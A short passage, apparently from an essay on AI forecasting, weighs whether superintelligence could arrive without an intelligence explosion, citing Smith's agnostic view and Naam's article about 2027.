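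Someone can therefore doubt an explosion and still expect superintelligence to arrive. Smith, who published Naam's article on his blog, is agnostic about the explosion but thinks that, with or without one, AI will probably soon be far better than people at most or all things. If he is right, superintelligence could arrive well before most of the surveyed researchers expected, even if Naam is right about 2027.
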